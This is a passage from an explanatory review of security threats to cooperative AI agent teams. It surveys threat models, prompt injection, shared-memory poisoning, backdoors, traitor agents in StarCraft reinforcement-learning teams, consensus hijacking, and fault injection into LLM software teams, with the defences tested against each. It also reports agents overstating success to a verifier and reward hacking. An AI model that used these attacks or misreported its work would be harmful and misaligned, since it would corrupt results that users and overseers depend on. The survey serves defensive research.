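# Security of AI agent teams that share an objective: threat models and simulation findings

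## What a team of AI agents is and how attacks on it are described

A team of AI agents is a group of programs that divide a task, exchange messages and deliver one joint result. Each agent usually runs on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to generate text. Agents may also run code, query a database or send an email. Developers already use such teams for software engineering and scientific research. Because the agents depend on one another's work, one bad agent can spoil the result even if all the others do their jobs properly.

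The study of such failures is called multi-agent security. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines it as the study of threats that arise or grow through interaction between agents, the defences against them, and the losses in performance and coordination that those defences cause. It distinguishes closed, cooperative systems from open ones, in which agents may have competing aims. A team has a shared objective when its users judge the whole team by one joint result, and such a team is a closed system.

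A user might ask a software team of three agents for a program that reads a folder of invoices and lists the unpaid ones. A planner splits the job into parts, a coder writes the program, and a tester runs it on sample invoices and reports what fails. Anything one agent sends another is a message, including the planner's instructions, the coder's files, and the tester's report. A tool is any outside function that an agent can call, such as the search engine the coder uses to look up a library. The agents also have a shared memory, here a page of project notes that each can read and edit. The topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Here it is a short chain with one loop, since the tester may return code to the coder. The planner is also the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the parts and revises the plan when something goes wrong.

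This sketch leaves out trust management, the term He, Xing and colleagues (2025) use in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* for a rule by which an agent decides whether to accept a message. They say most frameworks at the time had no such rule, and agents acted on any message they received.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) divides larger teams into hierarchies under a supervisor, pipelines, groups of peers who debate or criticise one another, and dynamic teams whose members or links change during the task. Which structure best tolerates a faulty member is an empirical question. Some teams also give the same subtask to several agents at once. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a manager agent that collects the answers and combines them into one using an aggregation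 rule, such as a majority vote or a summary.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works, require a team of AI agents to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. Two agents that run on the same model qualify, but a single agent that samples five answers and keeps the most common one does not.

### The parts of a threat model

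A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, controls and knows, and of which parts of the system the analyst assumes are trustworthy. A successful attack means little without one, because the same team may resist an outsider but not an attacker who controls its coding agent.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack on the correctness of a result. Let *y* be the team's final answer and *y\** the correct one. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer and tries to minimize Pr(*y* = *y\**). A targeted attacker chooses one wrong answer, *y′*, and tries to maximize Pr(*y* = *y′*). For the invoice program, a crash would be enough for an untargeted attacker, while a targeted attacker might want a program that runs normally but skips one supplier's invoices. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so over the same trials the targeted count can't exceed the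 untargeted count.

Other attackers have goals that depend little on the team's answer. He and colleagues list resource exhaustion, in which messages keep getting longer or tools return excessive data until the team stalls or the bill becomes very high. They also list privacy leakage, in which one agent gets others to reveal confidential material, and harmful actions such as unauthorised payments.

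The simplest way to attack a team is to control one of its agents. Wang and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: the team may include an agent from an untrusted supplier, one of several organisations that run the team may be malicious, or the attacker may break into the computer on which an honest agent runs.

In prompt injection, an attacker who has not broken into the system plants text where an agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction although its user never gave it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) formally defines the attack as changing the input *x* to *x* followed by a planted instruction *δ*. The attack succeeds if the agent's tool calls change and now include at least one that the agent has no authority to make. This definition fits theft and the destruction of files better than it fits attacks on a team's joint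 results. A coding agent that obeys a planted comment and writes a subtly wrong function may make only authorized tool calls, in which case the attack would arguably fall outside the definition.

An attacker can also work more slowly through the team's tools and memory. Ge describes an attacker who adds one false entry to a knowledge base that several agents share, crafted so that a search on a chosen question returns it. Every agent that asks that question then reads the entry, and an affected agent may write more false entries. A malicious plugin does its advertised job but also performs operations outside its declared permissions. An attacker can also intercept and rewrite messages between two agents, in which case every agent on the team remains honest.

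Yang and colleagues group attack routes by four starting positions: outside the system, at the user's interface, inside a member agent, or in shared infrastructure such as the coordinator, the message router or the memory store. The starting position is a poor guide to where the damage occurs. In one attack they trace, text from an external source enters a team, and trusted agents relay it to a coding or emailing agent that can act on it. Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it.

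An attacker may control one agent or several, and several agents may coordinate their answers. Describing an attack by the fraction of agents compromised, such as one in five, makes sense only while the team's membership stays fixed. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, but some teams recruit new agents as they work, which changes the total. The roles of the compromised agents also matter, because a compromised planner can corrupt every later step, whereas a compromised tester can only approve bad code or block good code.

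Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge on a scale from black-box (the attacker sees only what an ordinary user sees) through grey-box to white-box (the attacker sees everything). Wang and colleagues assume white-box access to the agents that the attacker controls, and consider separately whether the attacker knows the honest agents' answers, the aggregation rule, and the model the manager runs on. They concede that an attacker will seldom see all the honest answers, but include the case where the attacker does to put an upper bound on the threat. Ge assumes a black-box attacker who never adapts to the defence. Good results against such an attacker are little evidence of how the defence would perform against one who has studied it and tried again. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also classifies attackers by persistence, distinguishing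 those with a single chance from those who return session after session.

The last part of a threat model is what the analyst takes on trust, which is easily left unstated. In Wang and colleagues' model, the attacker can send the manager any response but never controls the manager. This simplification is reasonable, but it means the model doesn't cover a compromised manager. Even less can be taken on trust when the agents belong to different organisations. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such agents have no common authority to vouch for their identities, and that privacy rules may prevent any single party from reading all the logs.

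A complete threat model for the invoice team might be as follows. The attacker wants a program that skips one supplier, and controls only the coder, which came from an outside vendor. The attacker knows the planner's instructions but not the tester's sample invoices, and gets one attempt. The planner, the tester, the message channel and the project notes are trustworthy. Changing any one of these assumptions may change whether the team counts as secure.

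### Four sources of harm

If the program is wrong and the coder is at fault, the coder may simply have misread "unpaid" as "overdue", which is an honest error. An agent that makes errors is a faulty agent, whether or not anyone intends the errors. Even an honest error can spread to other agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a suspicious payment for a legitimate one, after which other agents confirm the mistake and act on it.

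An attacker may instead steer the coder, which makes it a compromised agent. The wrong program may be identical to one the coder could write by mistake. The difference shows over time, because only an attacker deliberately targets the tester's weakest point.

The term Byzantine agent comes from the theory of distributed systems, where it means a member that may behave in any way. It can lie, tell the planner one thing and the tester another, or work faultlessly until a critical moment. Baek and colleagues call this different in kind from independent error because such a member can exploit the team's coordination mechanism. The term describes the worst case, whatever its cause. A guarantee against Byzantine members therefore also covers milder kinds of faulty member, though the classical guarantee no longer holds once Byzantine members make up a third of the group. A simulated attacker that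 follows one fixed instruction throughout an experiment is compromised, but it falls far short of this worst case.

A team can also fail without an attacker or a plain mistake. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes delegation chains in which each agent restates the task slightly differently, and the last one completes something that nobody asked for. It also describes an agent that overstates its success to a verifier so that the verifier will not undo its work. Without any outside interference, that agent has shifted from pursuing the team's goal to pursuing a higher score for itself.

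The distinction matters mostly for choosing defences. Passwords and message signatures help keep intruders out, but they do nothing about a legitimate member that drifts from the team's objective. Having a second agent check the first one's work helps catch random errors, but it helps less when an attacker has compromised both agents.

### How the published taxonomies divide the field

Practitioners have mostly written lists of threats. In April 2025, OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) took the foundation's general catalogue of agent threats and applied it to teams. The catalogue's December revision has 17 entries, including poisoned communication between agents and rogue agents. That same month, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced a shorter list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its ten entries include insecure messages between agents,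 cascading failures and rogue agents.

The academic surveys of 2026 tend to classify attacks by several characteristics instead. Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a path from one of four starting positions, through one or more of six interfaces, to one of seven kinds of failure. The interfaces are the points at which something enters the team, a message passes, information is stored in memory, authority changes hands, the group commits to a decision, or a monitor intervenes. The failures include harmful influence that spreads beyond the agent where it began, a corrupted group decision, leaked secrets and loss of service. Baek and colleagues label each threat by the part it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the team structure in which someone has tested it. These labels omit the order of events, which Yang and colleagues want to record. *LLM agents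 security duality* (2026) sorts threats by source into flaws within the agent, outside attackers, and feedback between the agent and its surroundings. Baek and colleagues don't divide threats into internal and external because, they argue, one attack often crosses several boundaries.

These differences are largely matters of convenience, but the disagreement over harm without an attacker is more fundamental. OWASP's catalogue has an entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour, which its summary table describes as arising without direct malicious input. A few pages later, it says the same threat occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or an agent's tendency to get round its constraints. The catalogue also defines a "rogue agent" as a malicious or compromised agent, while in the top ten of the same month the term covers misalignment and self-directed action. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops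 First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as "compromised or misaligned agents". *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the category with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring rule, and gives threats that need no adversary their own label.

The two large surveys are stricter. Baek and colleagues include misaligned behaviour only if someone induced it, implanted it or could exploit it. Yang and colleagues count drift or a fall in accuracy as a security failure only if it violates a protected property that the study has stated beforehand. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, by contrast, want the threat model to include drift that looks harmless. Their wider definition seems more useful for a team whose success depends on one joint result, since the user receives the same broken program whether drift or an attack caused the fault. The stricter surveys are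 still right that a drop in accuracy alone does not show an attack.

Yang and colleagues also question whether failures seen in teams are caused by the team. A prompt injection that fools an agent working alone may also fool it in a team, without the team contributing to the failure. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 21 studied failures that a lone agent could also suffer, and only six of those 21 tested the lone agent for comparison. Evidence on teams is also limited, since 16 of the 22 attack studies with public materials that Baek and colleagues examined tested single agents.

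### Measures of damage

Loss of team performance is the difference between the team's score with and without the bad member. Resilience is the share of its normal performance that the team keeps when the bad member is present. Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's stated aim came about. Regret is the gap between the result obtained and either the best available joint result or a normal reference result. It is useful when results are measured in points or costs.

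An attack can have a high success rate and cause little loss of performance, or the reverse. Suppose the attacker wants the invoice program to skip one supplier. If the program does so and otherwise works perfectly, the attack success rate is 100% and the loss on an ordinary test set may be close to zero. If the coder produces unusable code instead, the loss is total but the targeted success rate is zero.

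Attack success rates from different studies may not be comparable. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited compute such a rate, but the unit may be an agent, a message or a whole run, so 60% in one study can describe a different event from 60% in another. Baek and colleagues propose three levels of success: the model's response changes, the agent's plan or action changes, or something in the world verifiably changes. An attack that only gets an agent to repeat a planted sentence reaches the first level. They also show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one study of intercepted messages, teams arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable, while in another, on the leakage of private data, chains were among the safer structures. The attackers also differed, so the studies do not contradict each other, but neither shows that chains are safe or unsafe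 in general.

For any defence, Baek and colleagues ask for figures on the team's performance on ordinary tasks as well as its security, and on the model calls, delay and human attention the defence requires. A tester that rejects everything would stop every attack on the invoice program, but it would also reject good work.

### A chain and a vote

A team's reliability depends heavily on how it combines its work. If a chain has five steps, each right 95% of the time, and any single failure ruins the result, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If an attacker lowers one step's accuracy to 20%, the chain's probability of success falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.20, or about 16%.

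Now let five agents vote on a yes-or-no question, each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least three are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If one of the five voters is always wrong, at least three of the other four must be right for the majority to be right. The probability of that is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or about 82%, which is slightly better than the 80% for one honest agent alone. If two voters are always wrong, all three honest ones must be right, and the probability drops to 51%. If three are always wrong, the majority is never right.

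| Measure | Chain, one step at 20% | Vote, one voter always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the attack | 77% | 94% |
| Right under the attack | 16% | 82% |
| Loss of performance | 61 points | 12 points |
| Resilience | 21% | 87% |
| Attacked runs that end wrong | 84% | 18% |

A study might report the bottom row as the success rate of an untargeted attack. For the vote, this rate is 18%, but about a third of those failed runs would have gone wrong even with five honest voters. Regret also depends on the reference score. For the chain, it is 84 points measured against a perfect score and 61 measured against the normal score.

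All of this assumes that the agents err independently, but agents that share a model often do not. Yang and colleagues note that shared models, prompts or sources can make agents behave alike without any collusion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If all five honest voters fail on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single voter. If they fail together on half the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right about 87% of the time. In a chain, shared failures leave more tasks intact: 95% if all steps fail on the same tasks, compared with 77% if they fail independently.

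The count of compromised agents is also unreliable when agents share a model. A planted text that sways one copy of the model will probably sway the other copies that read it, so an attack described in the threat model as one bad voter in five may in practice produce three or four.

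## Game-playing teams with one compromised member

Researchers studied compromised members in game-playing teams before studying them in teams of language models. The agents in these games are small neural networks that are trained for a single task and do not communicate in language. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. An agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on its observations.

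In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several policies train together to raise a shared team reward. At each time step *t*, every agent observes part of the game state and chooses an action, and the team receives a reward *r*ₜ. Training aims to maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count a little less. During training, a central network can see the whole state, but in play each agent has only its own observations.

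Most of these studies attack QMIX, a training method that gives each agent a network to score its available actions. A second network, the mixer, combines the scores of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total reward, which lets training credit individual agents for the joint result.

The standard test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is an agent that sees only its surroundings, and the game's built-in program controls the other side. The team earns reward for damage, kills and victory, usually up to a total of 20. On the map 2s3z, each side has two Stalker units and three Zealot units.

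### Altering what one unit sees

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) attacks a QMIX team on this map. The attacker can alter the observations of one Stalker, chosen in advance, but has no control over the other four units.

The attacker first has to learn which wrong actions do the most harm. To find them, Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new policy for the Stalker that minimizes the team's reward. They kept the other four policies fixed, so the attacker can treat them as part of the environment. This training requires only the ability to play games with the team. They did not rely on the mixer because it was trained on agents that always chose their best action, so its reward estimates are inaccurate when one of them does not.

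The attacker must then make the Stalker's original policy choose those harmful actions. The Stalker's observation consists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. The attack calculates how each number affects the score of each action, then changes the numbers two at a time until the harmful action has the highest score. This step requires the victim's model parameters, although the attacker might be able to use a copy of the model instead. Modest changes cannot produce some harmful actions because they are too far from the Stalker's normal choice, so the best version of the attack also penalizes these actions when learning which ones to target.

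The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% (99.8% in the paper's results table) to 0%. The changes to the 96 numbers in the observation totaled 8.3 on average. The team lost 10.62 points of reward when the attacker altered the observations, almost the same as the 10.65 it lost when the attacker controlled the Stalker directly. The Stalker left its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly beaten, and then walked towards the enemy.

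The team's resilience was zero when measured by win rate but 47% when measured by reward, because a losing team still earns points for the damage it does. When the Stalker acted at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games, so learning the worst actions removed only the last few wins. An attack that pushed the Stalker away from its preferred action, without steering it toward a particular alternative, left the team winning 28.7%.

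### Corrupted rewards and traitors

An attacker could also corrupt the training signal or take over a unit. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks on observations, rewards and actions. It tested them against QMIX and MAPPO, a training method that adjusts policies directly and uses a central network to judge them, on 2s3z and a map with eleven Marines on each side. The observation attack made small changes to the agents' inputs. The reward attack reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training game. The action attack turned one unit into a "traitor" by training its policy to make the team lose while its team-mates' policies stayed fixed.

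| Win rate | QMIX, 2s3z | MAPPO, 2s3z | QMIX, 11 Marines | MAPPO, 11 Marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered observations | 9% | 66% | 0% | 31% |
| Reversed rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One traitor | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 32 games, so the 6% win rate is two wins. MAPPO withstood altered observations much better than QMIX, but it had no such advantage against the other attacks. Unlike the others, the reward attack needs access to training and compromises no particular member. It mainly reversed the large rewards for hurting enemies, and the agents learned to run away.

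The traitor's effect on the eleven-Marine team is harder to explain than the Stalker's effect on a team of five. Guo and colleagues point out that ten Marines with learned policies beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time on a standard map, so a team can still win without one Marine's firepower. They conclude that the traitor's behaviour disturbed its team-mates' decisions. But the successful ten had trained as a team of ten. The traitor's team-mates had trained with a useful eleventh member, and they may have lost because they had never practised without one.

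*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a traitor designed to mislead its team-mates. The traitor cannot alter their observations or read their model parameters, and it influences them only through its own visible behaviour. During training, it sees the full state of the game and learns to predict each team-mate's next action. A second learning program chooses a harmful target action for each team-mate, and the traitor earns extra reward when the predicted actions move closer to those targets. During the attack, the traitor has only its own observations.

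A common measure of influence between agents is mutual information, the amount that knowing one agent's action tells an observer about another's. If *a* is the traitor's action and *b* a team-mate's next action, then, given the state and the other agents' actions,

*I*(*a*; *b*) = *H*(*b*) − *H*(*b* | *a*),

where *H* measures uncertainty. A traitor can increase this quantity without influencing anyone, by choosing actions that match what the team-mate was about to do anyway. That lowers the second term, so Li and colleagues dropped it and built their measure from the first. In the two tasks where they tested the change, putting the second term back weakened the attack.

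The method beat four earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten Marines against eleven, the traitor's team-mates split up, reached the enemy at different times, and spread their fire over many targets instead of destroying one enemy at a time. The researchers also tested the attacks on ten small physical robots that had to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the traitor moved away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new method, one other robot left the group and joined the traitor. The damage was small, but this is clearer evidence of misleading behaviour than a lost battle, because the traitor's absence alone could lose a battle but would not have sent another robot to the wrong place.

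A compromised agent may also behave normally until a chosen moment. *BLAST* (2025) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker implants during training and later activates with a trigger. Without the trigger, the StarCraft team's win rate returned to about its earlier level, so ordinary test games would not reveal the backdoor. After the trigger, the unmodified team-mates attacked less, moved more and stopped concentrating their fire.

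### Teams that average their estimates

Some learning teams have no central trainer. Each agent sees only its own reward, and agents share what they have learned by repeatedly averaging their estimates with their neighbours'. One agent that sends its estimates but ignores everyone else's can take control of such a team.

Suppose two honest agents start at 0 and a third stays at 10. In each round, each honest agent replaces its value with the average of all three. If *x* is the honest agents' current value, their next value is (2*x* + 10)/3, which gives 3.3, 5.6, 7.0, 8.0 and so on towards 10, reaching 9.8 after ten rounds. If the third agent had also averaged, all three would have settled at 3.3 after one round.

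Adding honest agents slows the team's convergence to 10 but does not prevent it. With one stubborn member, each round multiplies the distance to 10 by 2/3 in a team of three and by 99/100 in a team of 100. The larger team takes 69 rounds to cover half the distance.

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proved a corresponding result for agents that are also learning. The honest agents try to maximize the average of everyone's rewards, and they exchange and average their estimates of that quantity and of how good each state is. If exactly one agent, the adversary, skips the averaging step, all the estimates converge to those it would reach from its own rewards alone. The honest agents then choose actions that serve the adversary's objective. Their own experience cannot prevent this, because the learning steps shrink towards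 zero over time while the weights used in averaging do not. The proof assumes that the estimates are linear functions and that the network is connected on average.

They also ran a simulation with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Five agents on a six-by-six grid each had to reach their own target square, with penalties for distance and collisions. After 200 training games, all five reached their targets when there was no adversary, but only the adversary reached its target when there was one. One possible defence is to discard extreme values before averaging, which the section on reaching agreement covers.

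### Robust training in 2025 and 2026

Newer defences train the team under attack, so that its members learn to compensate. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first built a stronger attack to train against. It forces one unit into a harmful action, then over the next few steps does the same to the team-mates whose behaviour changes most in response. It uses a prediction model to choose the moments when this would do the most damage. Unlike the earlier attacks, it compromises several members, though only briefly.

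Averaged over six StarCraft maps, the Wolfpack attack cut the win rate of an ordinary QMIX team from 98.7% to 39.4%. A team trained against the attack with WALL, a method from Lee, Hwang and colleagues, won 93.4% of games under attack and 99.4% in normal play. Two older methods lowered the win rate in normal play, to 92.5% and 94.7%. The WALL team also won 93.6% of games against a different attack that targets one unit at a time. Lee, Hwang and colleagues call their test attacks unseen, but the Wolfpack attack had the same design in testing as in training and differed only in its random seeds.

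A year later, the same laboratory introduced a harder test in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The attack divides the team into two groups, hides each group from the other, and replaces some units' actions with ones that reveal as little as possible about what the other group is doing. The paper's defence, IBAL, trains the team under this attack, with a new random division in each game. The table gives win rates on 2s3z, the map Lin and colleagues used.

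| Training | No attack | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97.6% | 39.2% | 3.1% | 0% |
| WALL | 98.9% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| IBAL | 99.5% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 81.7% |

WALL's protection largely disappeared when the type of attack changed. IBAL kept most of its performance against the Wolfpack attack, which it was not trained against, though it performed worse than WALL on that attack.

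The last column helps explain the 2020 result. An ordinary team loses every game when one unit is missing, so its 0% win rate with a compromised Stalker is not evidence that the Stalker deceived the other units. Four units are strong enough to win, since four IBAL-trained units usually do. The ordinary team's main weakness seems to be that its members learned to play only as a complete team.

IBAL's success with a missing unit is a fairly mild test of generalization, because its training on this map isolated at most one unit at a time, which must look to the others much like losing one. With one of three Marines disabled, IBAL won only 25% of games, and no method could cope with two disabled units on the four smaller maps. In a newer version of the benchmark that randomizes units and starting positions, an IBAL team of five Terran units (one of the game's three factions) won 78.1% of games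 normally and 48.8% under the interaction-breaking attack, compared with 60.9% and 10.9% for ordinary QMIX.

In these tests, making teams robust reduced their performance in normal play little or not at all. It required additional training and some computation to estimate how strongly the agents influence one another, though Lee, Kang and colleagues say this computation lengthened training only slightly. However, there is evidence that a team can become too cautious. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) trains teams for changes in the environment rather than for a compromised member. It finds that robust training need not reduce normal performance and sometimes improves it, but that preparing for very large changes makes the team play worse.

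Neither the WALL nor the IBAL comparison includes a traitor that controls one unit for the whole game and has trained against the specific defended team. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the team has to learn its defence while hidden attackers are already among its members.

### From game teams to language teams

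The win rates above are poor predictions for teams of language models. In a StarCraft battle between equal sides, losing one unit quickly puts a team at a permanent disadvantage, whereas an orchestrator that receives a useless file from its coder can ask for another or assign the work to a different agent. Language agents also usually receive their roles when the task begins instead of learning them over millions of practice steps with the same team-mates, so they may depend less on every member behaving exactly as expected.

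Teams of language agents are more exposed than StarCraft teams in other ways. StarCraft units learn about one another only from visible facts such as position and health, so a traitor has to mislead them through its movements. A language agent can claim to have run a test that it never ran. Its team-mates can ask for proof, which StarCraft units cannot do, but a good explanation can also persuade them. Lin and colleagues needed the victim's model parameters to alter its observations, while a prompt injection may need only a web page that the agent will read.

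The defence is also hard to transfer to teams of commercial language models. WALL and IBAL retrain every member over millions of simulated steps, using an automatic score. Developers usually cannot retrain commercial models together, and many office tasks have no reliable automatic score.

The comparison with a missing member does transfer from games to other agent teams, and it is easy to run. For the invoice team, a developer could run the task once with a coder that returns nothing and once with a coder that returns sabotaged code. If the team notices the missing code and recovers but delivers the sabotaged program, the harm comes from misplaced trust in the coder, and adding a spare coder would not fix it. If both runs fail, the team depends too heavily on one member, whether or not anyone attacks it.

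## Software, mathematics and translation teams with one faulty member

Language agents rarely train together, so a team's protection against a bad member depends mostly on how its developer arranges it: who gives instructions, who checks the work, and whether any job is done twice. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared six existing teams in three arrangements. The researchers made one agent in each team faulty and measured how far the team's score fell. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now well out of date.

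In a linear team, each agent passes its work forward and receives no feedback. MetaGPT uses this structure to imitate a software company with five agents, and Self-collaboration uses it with an analyst, a coder and a tester. In a flat team, agents talk back and forth without a leader. Camel pairs a user agent, which gives instructions, with an assistant agent that carries them out. In SPP, one model plays two to five characters, so it may not count as a team if members must be separately addressable. Hierarchical teams combine one-way and two-way communication. In MAD, two debaters argue and a judge decides. AgentVerse recruits experts for the task, including a solver and a critic.

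The four tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, were 164 short Python problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the Python problems.

### Two ways to make an agent faulty

The first method, AutoTransform, uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role description. The model identifies the agent's job, lists ways to do it subtly wrong, and adds them to the description while keeping the agent's apparent function. The second, AutoInject, leaves the agent itself unchanged but intercepts its messages and replaces some lines or sentences with wrong ones. The share of messages altered, *P*ₘ, is 1 by default, and the share of lines or sentences replaced in each altered message, *P*ₑ, is 0.2.

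AutoTransform gives much less control over the error rate. When Huang and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 agent to put syntax errors in 20% of its lines, it averaged 1.6%. When they asked for 40%, it averaged 9.5%, and single outputs ranged from 0 to 90%. GPT-3.5 agents also tended to stop following the sabotage instructions as the conversation grew and team-mates asked for corrections. GPT-4o agents followed their harmful roles more reliably. Averaged over the three structures, rewritten roles cut the GPT-4o score from 67.5 to 49.3, compared with 56.2 for inserted errors. With GPT-3.5, the two methods did about equal damage. The honest agents in the GPT-4o teams ran on the same model as the saboteur but did not offset its more effective sabotage.

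Spreading errors across many messages lowered scores more than concentrating them in a few. On the Python problems with GPT-3.5, the six teams averaged 64.7 normally and 60.6 when AutoInject altered a fifth of the lines in a fifth of the messages. Tripling the share of altered messages lowered the average to 47.5, while tripling the share of altered lines in each lowered it only to 53.8, although both changes corrupt the same expected share of the agent's output, 12%. A badly broken message is easier to notice, and an agent that is usually right can repair the damage in its next message.

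### Losses by task

The teams lost an average of 22.6 points on code, 9.9 on mathematics, 5.4 on text evaluation and 4.7 on translation across both models and both methods. Huang and colleagues attribute this order to how much rigour each task requires, since one wrong line can make a whole program fail, while a translation with one odd phrase is still mostly right.

That is plausible, but the mathematics teams also had fewer points to lose. Without a faulty member, they averaged only 30 points using GPT-3.5 and 54 using GPT-4o. As a share of the normal score, the average loss was about 24% for mathematics and 31% for code, a much smaller gap than the gap in points.

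The translation result is even weaker evidence of resilience. When a GPT-3.5 agent worked alone with a rewritten role, its code score fell from 58.4 to 3.9, but its translation score stayed at 68.4 with no team-mates to correct its work. Either the agent did not sabotage the translations or the automatic score did not register the sabotage. In both cases, we can learn little about a translation team from a small drop in its score.

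### Which faults do the most damage

The table gives scores on the Python problems with GPT-3.5 when AutoInject altered a fifth of the lines in every message from the faulty agent. "Wrong logic" is code that runs but does the wrong thing. "Broken syntax" is code that violates the rules of the language, for example by leaving out a bracket.

| Team | Structure | Normal | Wrong logic | Broken syntax |
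|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 39.2 | 47.8 |

Logic errors did more damage than syntax errors on average. Language models are trained on a great deal of correct code, so a missing bracket stands out from what they were trained on, whereas a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0 resembles ordinary code. An agent has to understand what the program is for to notice the second error. But the average depends heavily on Self-collaboration, which runs its code through an external compiler that catches nearly every syntax error. In SPP and AgentVerse, syntax errors did more damage than logic errors.

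Agents also trusted comments more than code. In one example, a team spotted a bug but accepted the same code when a comment claimed that someone had fixed the bug. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six teams.

A faulty agent did more harm if its job was to instruct others. Rewriting the role of Camel's User lowered the code score more than rewriting the Assistant's, and in MetaGPT a faulty product manager did more damage than a faulty engineer. The Assistant's role is to carry out instructions, so it has little reason to question a bad one. A follow-up on the arithmetic questions tested pairs of faulty agents in AgentVerse. With rewritten roles, the score was 14 when the solver and critic were faulty and 2 when the solver and planner were. With inserted errors, the scores were 14 and 12, a difference of one question out of 50, so the evidence that the planner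 is especially important comes mainly from the first comparison. A later section covers coordinators hijacked by an outsider.

Sometimes a fault improved the result. In one Camel run, a Fibonacci function already contained a wrong line when AutoInject added another just below it. The second agent noticed only the new error, but the first agent corrected both while fixing it. In MAD, the debaters share a model and can end up repeating themselves. Huang and colleagues suggest that an obvious error helps them stop. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD on text evaluation with GPT-3.5. I would not rely on these gains, because nine of the 11 cases were in translation or text evaluation, where the tests were small and the scores less exact.

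### Two defences and what they recovered

Huang and colleagues tried two defences on the weaker structures. The Challenger changes every agent's role so that, before doing its own work, the agent judges whether the message it has received contains deliberate errors. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads every message and rewrites any that look wrong.

The best result came from using both on Self-collaboration. The team normally scores 76.2 on the Python problems. A faulty coder brought it down to 43.3 in this test, and the two defences brought it back to 75.0. The share of the loss recovered is

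(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 ≈ 96.4%,

which leaves the team two problems short of its normal result.

This recovery requires extra computation, since the Inspector needs at least one more model call for each message and the Challenger makes every agent do an extra check. The test conditions also favoured the defences. The Challenger's instructions include a warning to each agent that a malicious member is present. This was true in the experiment, but it would be false in most ordinary use and might lead agents to reject good work. The faulty coder also did not know about the defences or adapt to them.

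### Does a hierarchy protect the team?

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams because these teams lost the least under every combination of model and method. The table gives the losses in points, averaged over the tasks.

| Model and type of fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
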